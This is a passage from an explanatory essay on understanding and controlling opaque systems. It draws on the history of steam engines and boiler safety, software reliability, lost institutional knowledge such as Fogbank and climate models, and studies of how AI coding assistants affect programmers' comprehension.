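Doctors were confused and distrustful when guidance on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the problem is not limited to machines.

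Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat the problem as one of access. Sometimes nobody has recorded what changed. Sometimes a record exists, but it is in technical documents that a doctor has no time to open during an emergency, or that she may find too technical or too vague to use. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds under which developers would disclose a change once it is large enough to affect how a particular group of users should rely on the system. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes that matter to a doctor would not trigger one.

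The doctor can use a threshold to detect that the system has become less reliable for, say, older patients, which helps her decide when to be careful. The system is still opaque to her, because she can't use the threshold to find out why this patient's diagnosis is different.

### Weak evidence about the world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argued in 2022 that our understanding of a phenomenon is often limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She therefore thinks that the inside of the network is often the wrong place to look. Her paper *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* restates and extends the 2022 argument.

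Sullivan compares a network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles with one that classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces. The first did better than dermatologists on new images. The makers of the second hoped it would support a hormonal theory of sexual orientation. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the melanoma network can add to what they understand. The supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Since the two networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan argues, opacity can't explain why we learn more from the melanoma network.

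The comparison is persuasive when the goal is to understand skin cancer or sexual orientation, but an operator who has to foresee a network's mistakes also needs to understand the network. Testing it from the outside can help here too, and can show, for example, that the melanoma network is accurate only on white skin. But Sullivan's other example shows the value of looking at how a network reaches its answers. Heat maps of the face classifier showed that it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle, which undermined the claim that it had detected something about facial structure.

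Sullivan accepts that both kinds of evidence matter, and thinks we should demand more of each when a mistake would do more harm. A network that reads handwritten digits needs little scrutiny, but a network meant to identify gay people from their faces needs much more, because many societies discriminate against gay people and because earlier theories about judging character from faces were used to justify racism and eugenics.

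### Is "opacity" one problem?

Physicists who can't reconstruct a discarded collision and doctors who can't explain a changed diagnosis both complain of opacity, but they may mean different things by it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that some writers apply the word to computations and others to models, and that it may describe either a system or the situation of the people who use it. Müller doubts that a single theory could cover everything people ask about opacity.

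Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from the difficulties that scientists report, such as being unable to predict accurately what a network will do, and asks whether opacity in Humphreys' sense explains them. Beisbart finds that some forms of machine learning are opaque in this sense, but that this is only part of the cause. Another part is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the networks.

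A climate scientist can't follow the $10^{15}$ operations in a climate model but can still describe what it does in terms of winds, clouds and ocean currents, because its builders wrote the program in those terms. The retinal network may need far fewer operations to classify a photograph, but nobody has comparable terms for describing how it gets from the pixels to the answer. The climate model could well be more opaque by Humphreys' measure, yet its users can explain much more of its behavior.

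Beisbart suggests that we could either use "opacity" for all these difficulties or reserve it for the specific problem that does most to explain them. The broader use is closer to how people already speak, but it can mislead anyone who has to fix something. A hospital that complains of an "opaque" system might need documents from the supplier, more training for its staff, a record of what the last update changed, or an explanation of the network that nobody can yet give.

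## Have people built things that work before they understood them?

People have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them, although they seldom began in complete ignorance. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for well over a century before physicists had a sound theory of heat, and builders steadily improved them by trial and error. Steam boilers also became safer, but only after explosions had killed thousands of people.

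### Steam before thermodynamics

In 1698 Thomas Savery, an English inventor, patented a steam pump for draining mines. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* explains that steam condensed inside a vessel and left a vacuum, so water rose through a pipe into it, and high-pressure steam then drove the water higher. Metalworkers could not yet make vessels strong enough to hold steam at several times atmospheric pressure, so the pump was no use in deep mines, though it could fill reservoirs up to about 30 feet high.

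Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, avoided high-pressure steam. The engine he built near Birmingham in 1712 had a large upright cylinder with a piston inside. The piston hung from one end of a pivoted beam and the pump rod from the other. Steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a vacuum. The air outside then pushed the piston down, and the beam pulled up the pump rod.

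The cylinder was 21 inches across and the vacuum was worth about half an atmosphere, or 7.35 pounds on each square inch. The force on the piston was therefore

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\times 21^2 \times 7.35 \approx 2{,}550\ \text{pounds},$$

or about a ton and a quarter. Anyone who knew the pressure of the air could have worked this out without knowing what heat is.

According to a familiar saying, science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. John Desaguliers, a popular lecturer and contemporary of Newcomen, attributed almost every improvement in the engine to chance. Marten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who was also a contemporary, reported that Newcomen discovered the jet of cold water by accident, when cooling water leaked into the cylinder and the piston came down so hard that its chain broke.

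Ferguson finds both men vain and opinionated and points out that Newcomen would still have had to work out from the wreckage what had happened. Newcomen could also draw on earlier science. In the seventeenth century Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that air exerts pressure, and Guericke, Huygens and Papin had looked for ways to make it do work. In 1690 Papin published a design in which condensing steam created a vacuum under a piston. Ferguson calls these ideas indispensable to Newcomen's engine, though there is no record of what Newcomen had read.

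James Watt improved the steam engine long before anyone had a general theory of how an engine turns heat into work. In 1763 Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, began repairing a model of Newcomen's steam engine. He realised that the engine would waste less heat if the steam condensed in a separate chamber, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769, and his engines were twice as efficient as the best of Newcomen's type. Watt did know some of the latest science, because he talked with the chemist Joseph Black, who had discovered that water takes in a lot of heat as it boils without getting hotter.

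The French engineer Sadi Carnot took a large step towards one in 1824, when he argued that there is a limit to how efficient any engine can be. University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* explains that he still misunderstood heat. He thought that it passed through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a waterwheel, whereas some of it actually turns into work. In modern terms, if the steam has temperature $T_h$ and the condenser $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat that can become work is

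$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}.$$

A steam engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can convert at most $1 - 303/373$, or about 19%, of its heat into work. Newcomen and Watt had no way to calculate this limit. Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the engine's thermodynamics to around 1860.

It may have taken so long partly because people looking at an engine saw rods moving and steam flowing but not the fire, and because many early builders had also worked on waterwheels.

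The two sides of the dispute are talking about different sciences. Early builders had a good theory of the force on a piston but a poor one of the heat that produced it. They could estimate how much an engine would lift, but not how little coal a perfect engine would need. They could also control an engine's speed. In 1788 Watt fitted a governor, a pair of spinning balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Millers already used the device to adjust their grindstones.

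Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, thinks people usually build things that work before they understand them. In Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, he says you have to look hard for cases in which the theory was well worked out before the practice.

### Exploding boilers

Carnot's limit rises as the steam gets hotter, and hotter steam in a boiler means higher pressure. Engine builders found without the formula that high pressure gave more power for less fuel. The American computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts what happened next as a warning to programmers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021.

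Watt kept his steam between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch and opposed anything higher as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States introduced high-pressure engines. In September 1803 a boiler blew up at Greenwich. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who attributed the explosion to a labourer stopping the engine without releasing the safety valve while the boy trained to run it was away catching eels.

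Stopping the engine was dangerous because the fire went on making steam that had nowhere to go. How long the labourer had to correct his mistake depended on how much steam the boiler held. According to *The steam engine*, an old treatise on the subject, a common low-pressure boiler held about ten times the steam that one stroke of the engine used. Suppose a boiler holds enough for $n$ strokes, and the fire makes one more stroke's worth in the time a stroke would take. If the engine stops and the valve sticks, then after the time of $k$ strokes the steam is denser by a factor of

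$$\frac{n+k}{n}.$$

The density triples after 20 strokes with $n = 10$ and after two with $n = 1$, as in a very compact boiler. At the pace of Newcomen's engine, 14 strokes a minute, this takes about 86 seconds in the first case and 9 in the second.

Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves, meant to release steam when the pressure grew dangerous, and lead plugs, meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, including how pressure built up and corrosion weakened the metal. They also assumed that owners and operators would be careful and competent, but many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

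The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the study of the mechanical arts, spent six years investigating why boilers exploded. The federal government paid for the apparatus with its first research grant for a technological subject. The investigators exposed errors in popular theories about steam and explosions, wrote guidelines for building safer boilers, and urged Congress to set standards for the engineers who ran them.

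Congress passed a first steamboat law in 1838, but it relied largely on holding owners responsible for deaths caused by neglect. It set no proper criteria for inspecting boilers and no qualifications for engineers, since many people believed that owners would be careful out of self-interest. Explosions continued, and after several more disasters Congress passed a stronger law in 1852 and created the first federal agency to regulate private business. The number of steamboat accidents then fell.

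### Which controls worked before the science did?

The simplest control that worked was to keep the pressure low. The safety valve on Newcomen's boiler opened when the steam pressure exceeded atmospheric pressure by about 1.5 pounds per square inch. A badly made boiler at that pressure may leak or split, but it has little energy to release. A high-pressure boiler remains dangerous, so the valve has to work every time. Leveson draws the same distinction for fire, between building with materials that won't burn and depending on sprinklers. But low-pressure engines were less powerful and less economical, so owners did not stay with them.

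Enforced standards also worked. The best evidence is the 1852 law, which covered only steamboats. Boilers on locomotives and in factories went on exploding, though their builders had access to the same scientific knowledge, so knowledge alone wasn't enough. Britain began to enforce high standards later in the century, and in 1905 it had 14 deaths from boiler explosions against 383 in the United States, which had about twice as many people. These comparisons aren't experiments, since boilers and crews differed in other ways too, but the gap in deaths is very large.

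Records of failures helped to show what the standards should be. In 1872 Marten published *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, a collection of brief accounts he had gathered as chief engineer of a British company that inspected and insured boilers. An insurer has good reason to learn which faults come before an explosion, and can refuse to cover a boiler that has them.

None of these controls required a full theory. Engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after 1850, but the Franklin Institute's tests had already shown which beliefs were false and which designs were stronger. An inspector could use such findings to condemn a corroded boiler without knowing how steam forms.

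### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson sees the same pattern in software that controls dangerous machines. Methods for writing reliable software have lagged behind computer hardware, just as boilers lagged behind the steam engines they supplied. In both cases, people added safety features without knowing enough about why failures happened.

Her main example is a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. If each of three versions gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability

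$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is about 3 in 10,000, a large improvement. But the technique comes from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random and independently. Programmers' mistakes have causes, so three teams may all get the same difficult case wrong. Leveson cites several experiments that cast doubt on the assumption that the teams' errors are independent, although most computerised airliners of the time used the technique.

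The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, was more directly connected to the boilers. Its designers left out the usual hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous dose, because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the manufacturer added hardware protection.

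Leveson advises keeping critical programs simple and adding complexity only as experience allows. She contrasts two systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of plain code, and its builders could analyse it mathematically as well as test it. A British system then under review had 100,000 lines and ran on 300 to 400 microprocessors, which made such analysis impossible. It also combined running the reactor with shutting it down, two functions that safety engineers had learned to keep separate.

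The comparison is persuasive about organisations but less so about the technology itself, because people learn, if anything, less from trying out software than they did from trying out boilers. If a boiler's walls hold at 300 pounds per square inch in a test, engineers can be fairly confident at 60, since metal that survives a large load will normally survive a smaller one. Programs have no such safety margin, and one that handles a million inputs correctly may fail on the next, even if that input differs from the others by a single digit.

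### Measuring where theory is missing

Trial and error can be methodical. About fifty years after Newcomen's first engine, the engineer John Smeaton ran a series of tests to find the best proportions for the engine's parts, without changing its basic design. Vincenti, who studied a later example in detail, called this approach *parameter variation*, in which engineers measure how something performs while they systematically change its features or the conditions in which it runs.

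His example is the work of William Durand and Everett Lesley, who tested propellers at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. Designers could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough from the theory of the time. So Durand and Lesley made families of model propellers that differed in features such as blade width and angle, and measured how each one performed in a wind tunnel at different speeds. A designer could then look up the shape that suited a particular aircraft.

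Models are useful only if there is a way to carry the results over to full size. For propellers, engineers use a ratio that measures how far the aircraft advances in one turn, in propeller diameters:

$$J=\frac{V}{nD},$$

where $V$ is the speed through the air, $n$ the number of turns per second and $D$ the diameter. Suppose a model 3 feet across turns 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet per second, so that $J = 0.67$. A 9-foot propeller of the same shape, turning 20 times a second, has the same $J$ at 120 feet per second, or about 82 miles an hour. It should have nearly the same efficiency there as the model had in the tunnel.

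The method therefore needs some theory. Engineers must know which quantities matter and how they combine, even if they can't calculate the flow of air around a blade. They also need to know where the rule stops working. It fails when the blade tips approach the speed of sound, and measurements at lower speeds don't show this.

Tests sometimes reveal a problem that nobody knew to look for. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson planned to carry a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. His colleagues tested the idea and found that the thin iron along the top tended to buckle under compression, which engineers had not studied before. Few people built such bridges afterwards, but the findings helped designers of cranes and ships, and eventually of aircraft. Vincenti calls this kind of search "blind variation and selective retention", a phrase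 he borrows from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Engineers choose sensibly what to try, but they can't foresee the result, and they keep what works.

### The weighted wheel

Historians can't rerun the invention of the steam engine to see how much its builders' understanding mattered. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that tested the role of understanding with students in Lille, France. The students had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set to any of 12 positions, so there were $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible configurations.

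The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to set the wheel turning. A weight of mass $m$ at distance $r$ from the axle adds $mr^2$ to it, so moving a weight from the innermost position, 6.5 centimetres out, to the outermost, about 37 centimetres out, multiplies its contribution by about 33. Placing the weights at the top and on the downhill side further out than the others shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start, but moving any weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia.

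The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference.

The wheels got faster between the first and fifth students in the chains, but the students' understanding didn't improve. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour to 145.7, when the best possible was about 154. A run down the track took about 25 seconds instead of 29. The average test score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, both above the 3.33 expected from guessing.

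In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at a similar rate, and understanding again changed little, although the last students did slightly better. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six received one that mentioned both inertia and the centre of mass, 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test's questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern.

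Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this narrowing directly in a later experiment with the same wheel, reported in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*. They gave 160 people one of four theories and left another 40 to work without one. None of the 40 arrived at the full correct theory. Of those who were given it, 45% wrote it down again after trying the wheel themselves, so teaching helped. But 30% of those given a misleading theory also repeated that theory, even though they had just watched five wheels roll. People with a theory tried as many different wheels as people without one, but concentrated on the kind their theory favoured.

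Derex and colleagues mention a similar case from early jet engines. Engineers attached turbine blades to their disc at a point that let too much heat through, so they had to make the disc from a heavy, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to correct this by moving the point of attachment.

### Did understanding really stay the same?

The psychologist François Osiurak suspected that the Lille test had hidden some of what the students learned. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, his account of a partial replication in Lyon, he points out that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. Students who expected the three answers to come up equally often might choose it for about a third of the pairs, which would limit even a student with perfect understanding to a score of about 6.7. His team wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without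 the "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

The flaw would have lowered scores throughout the chain, so it doesn't by itself explain why they didn't rise. But it would also have narrowed their range, and with only ten questions, random variation could easily have hidden a modest improvement.

Osiurak explains technological progress by "technical reasoning", an ability to think about how physical objects work. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, objects that this term is poorly defined. It could mean ordinary reasoning applied to physical things, or a special way of thinking that evolved along with tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, the evidence shows only that people in present-day Western societies think when they handle tools. Heyes is responding to a later review by Osiurak and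 two colleagues, so she is questioning how such findings are interpreted, not the Lyon scores. She also criticises the rival school, which emphasises copying, for saying too little about what goes on in the minds of people who copy.

A third team repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, used the Lille test questions without the "no difference" option and graded people's written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved by about 0.4 points with each person in the chain until the fourth. Theories by the fifth people in the chains were worse, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but test scores had no clear relation to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong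 skill, since people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

This is probably the main reason the experiments disagree. Someone may know that moving the top weight outwards helped on the last try but be unable to say which of two unfamiliar wheels will win. Knowing what helped is useful for making the next wheel, but predicting the winner comes closer to the understanding an operator needs when conditions change. The Gothenburg results have their own weakness, because everyone after the first person in each chain inherited a written theory, and some of the improvement may have come from copying and polishing the text.

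In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex avoid having to measure people's understanding by removing what they could understand about a task. In two experiments with 900 people in total, some people adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that earned the same payments as the wheel's weights. A third group moved sliders whose payments the researchers had shuffled at random, so that no pattern connected one setting with the next.

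Payments rose along the chains in all three groups, so people can improve a design just by keeping what worked and passing it on, even when there are no causes to discover. Where there was a pattern, people earned more and improved faster early on. Seeing a real wheel gave no further advantage over the sliders. Reasoning about causes appears useful for finding a good design quickly, but not essential for finding one eventually.

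### When failure costs too much

In the second of these experiments, Saral and colleagues changed the goal so that the best wheels were very similar to wheels that would not roll. People who could follow the pattern made good progress at first, but their earnings levelled off after about the third person in the chain. As they approached the best designs, more of their attempts failed and earned nothing.

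For many machines, the most efficient design is close to one that breaks. A builder whose wheel failed lost less than a euro and began the next attempt a minute later, but a steamboat boiler failure killed eleven people on average, and the lessons were usually learned by people who had not been on board.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from success. The US senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped to defeat a bill on boiler safety, said that he had travelled widely by steamboat without ever having an accident, and that he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. But a boiler may make a hundred safe journeys before it bursts, and people learn little from those journeys about how close it came to bursting on each one.

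Neural networks have a similar limitation, since training also improves a system without explaining how it works. Even if a network has done well on familiar photographs, we can't be sure how it will do on photographs of a different kind of patient.

Engineers can run trials where failures do little harm. Stephenson's colleagues let model bridge tubes buckle before any train crossed the strait, and the Franklin Institute tested boilers away from passengers. But such tests protect people only if the model fails in the same way as the real thing, and someone has to understand the system well enough to judge whether it will. Aircraft makers depend on this kind of judgement because nobody can crash enough airliners to find out whether a new design is safe.

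## How do people lose their understanding of a system they already built?

Groups can lose their understanding of a system they built when the people who made it leave, or when people change it so often that nobody can follow it any more. The builders of early steam engines, by contrast, never had a full theory of them. Now that AI can write programs, developers may also finish one without ever having understood it.

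### What the programmers know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they work, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

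According to Naur, a programmer who wrote a company's payroll program knows which of the company's rules each part represents and why she wrote it that way. If the company introduces a new kind of leave, she can see where in the program it belongs.

Naur's first example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Yet in several major cases the group proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice.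 After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

His second example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The producer's own fault-finders had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

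Naur argues that the experts couldn't just write down what they knew, because fitting a new demand into a program requires seeing which of the program's existing capabilities it resembles. People recognise such similarities as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could state in a manual. He concludes that the theory is inseparable from human beings. This conclusion looks weaker now than it did in 1985. Neural networks recognise faces very well even though nobody has written down the criteria, so knowledge that people can't put into words may still exist outside their heads.

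Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory, meaning the programmers' understanding of it, breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody knows how to make it well. He thought it impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to throw the program away and solve the problem again from scratch. Newcomers can keep a program alive only if they work closely with people who already understand it, much as music students learn an instrument under a teacher.

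In both examples, good documentation was not enough for capable, motivated programmers to recover an understanding of the system, though two examples can't establish that recovery is impossible. The second example is also directly about control, because the people running the system couldn't diagnose it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had raised a similar worry in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He described huge programs that teams had built over many years and whose original programmers had mostly left by the time anyone depended on them. Nobody understood such a program as a whole, so nobody could safely make large changes to it. According to *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture, Weizenbaum thought this was a reason to keep computers from deciding matters such as law cases and battlefield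 plans. Rosenberg (1980) says in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis to which Weizenbaum contributed, that people who can't comprehend a system they depend on have to trust it.

The lecture illustrates the point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how it works but not why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. This is closer to Humphreys' opacity than to Naur's dead programs, because Deep Blue's builders had not forgotten anything.

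### A material that nobody could make any more

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. This seriously delayed the work, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*.

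According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, production went wrong because the new makers cleaned their ingredients by methods that hadn't existed when Fogbank was invented. The cleaning removed a substance that produced an impurity the first makers had needed without knowing it. Production resumed in 2008, after about ten years of work. Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009.

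Better records would not have been enough here. Naur's programmers knew more than they could write down, but the first makers of Fogbank could not have recorded the role of the impurity, because they didn't know about it. Their process worked partly because their ingredients were impure. A later team could follow the instructions, remove the impurity in what looked like an improvement, and produce a material that failed.

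The second team eventually understood the product better than the first team had. Once they knew what the impurity did, they could control the product's quality much more closely. So people can sometimes recover lost understanding, at least when they have a physical product to test and a decade to work on it.

Some people used the episode to argue that the United States should design replacement warheads instead of maintaining old ones, which is roughly Naur's advice about dead programs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, disagrees and argues that the government only had to give some priority to making Fogbank again.

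### Can anyone trace an error in a climate model?

Climate models rarely die in Naur's sense, because scientists keep working on them. But they grow for decades, and the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this makes it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell which part of a model caused a wrong result. They call this *confirmation holism*, meaning that the model can only be judged as a whole.

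Lenhard and Winsberg give several reasons why climate models become hard to understand. The modules for atmosphere, ocean and ice continually affect one another while the model runs, which blurs the boundaries between them. Programmers rely on kludges, the makeshift fixes that Creel describes. Each new model also inherits hard-to-change features from older ones. Scientists then tune their models, adjusting uncertain numbers until the results match observations, so an adjustment in one module can hide a mistake in another. They therefore expect that different models will go on giving different forecasts.

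Julian Newman replies in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* that this describes bad software engineering, not a law of complex models. Engineers expect defects, and to find them they divide a large program into manageable components with clear boundaries. If modellers skip this step to get something running, they take on "technical debt", a shortcut that leads to errors and maintenance work later. Newman cites a study of a large commercial-style system that had gone through many releases. Defects that crossed component boundaries took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were 6 to 8 times more likely to remain in the next release.

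These figures show that tangled defects are expensive, but not how many of them better design would have prevented. Newman's remedy also may not remove every dependency between parts of a model. Programmers can separate the code for the ocean from the code for the atmosphere, but the real ocean and atmosphere exchange heat and water, and a good model has to reproduce that exchange.

An experiment could help to decide between them. Suppose that a model makes the present climate 1.0°C too warm. With a new cloud module the error falls to 0.4°C, and with a new ocean module instead it falls to 0.8°C. If the two faults are separate, using both new modules should leave an error of 0.2°C. Let $E_0$ be the original error, $E_c$ and $E_o$ the errors with one new module, and $E_{co}$ the error with both. The part that belongs to neither module alone is

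$$I = E_{co} - E_c - E_o + E_0.$$

If the error with both modules is 0.2°C, then $I = 0$ and scientists can assign each share of the error to a module. If it is 0.9°C, then $I = 0.7$, and most of the original error depends on how the modules work together. Researchers could compare models that have clean boundaries with models full of kludges. If $I$ is small only in the clean ones, Newman is right about the cause. If it is large in both, the problem comes from the climate itself or from any attempt to model it. The number of runs needed grows quickly, since ten modules allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of old and new.

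Several recent climate models provide a natural test of Lenhard and Winsberg's claim of holism. The models' values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, fell outside the range that earlier models had led scientists to expect. *Fixing High-ECS Models* uses these models to revisit the claim. If modellers named the responsible module in advance and correctly predicted the effect of replacing it, that would count strongly against holism.

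O'Loughlin (2023) points out that climate scientists do diagnose errors in their models despite the models' complexity, which is evidence against the claim that diagnosis is impossible. But O'Loughlin suggests that they may rely on tacit knowledge of how the models behave. This knowledge seems very similar to Naur's "theory" and could disappear when the scientists retire. One proposed safeguard is for scientists to state which errors they expect and compile a shared "error repertoire" for their successors.

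### When an AI writes the code

Naur assumed that people who write a program come to understand it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn when an AI can write the program for them. They recruited 52 developers to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their work and produce a complete correct answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write the programs, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

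The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. On the quiz, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. However, the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. It was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

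Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
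| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no assistant. But the groups were tiny and people chose how they worked, so the better scorers may have been more interested in learning. The temptation to delegate is strong. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

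*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) examined whether people understand their own programs. Each of 35 people wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and in a third program that the person had never seen. People found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the unseen code. They said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in their AI-assisted code.

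AI still saved time overall on these small tasks. It cut writing time by about ten minutes and lengthened the search for errors by only half a minute. But people searched within the same session, and real faults often turn up months later in much larger programs. One participant had stopped checking as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

A coding agent, which edits the program directly, leaves its user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game with either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built better games faster, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, its users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the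 better code they had started from. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but less than the average chatbot user.

People who don't understand how a program works may also look for a fault in the wrong place. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes novices whose AI-written application worked right away. The researchers then removed the instruction that made it wait for data and the steps that undid a failed request. The screen still looked right under good conditions, and the novices who had used AI freely kept examining the buttons instead of the code that fetched the data.

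Some experiments have found no loss. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students Java code to read, with or without an AI to explain it. Most quiz scores were close to the maximum either way, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and the students could still see the code while they answered. Oertel and colleagues also mention an experiment by Alakmeh and others with 21 people that found no major difference, though a group that small could hide a moderate one.

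There is even evidence that using AI can improve people's later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an assistant. Access raised their later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.

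These results are fairly consistent if the harm comes from handing over the work rather than from having an AI available. White's students used AI to read code, while Balepur's used it to avoid writing code. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents than with the chat assistant they tested, because people using agents don't have to think about what to ask.

Over longer periods, the evidence is only correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of relying on AI generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for people on the rosters of two elite contests. Experts can also lose skills they already have, as pilots do when they leave the flying to automation.

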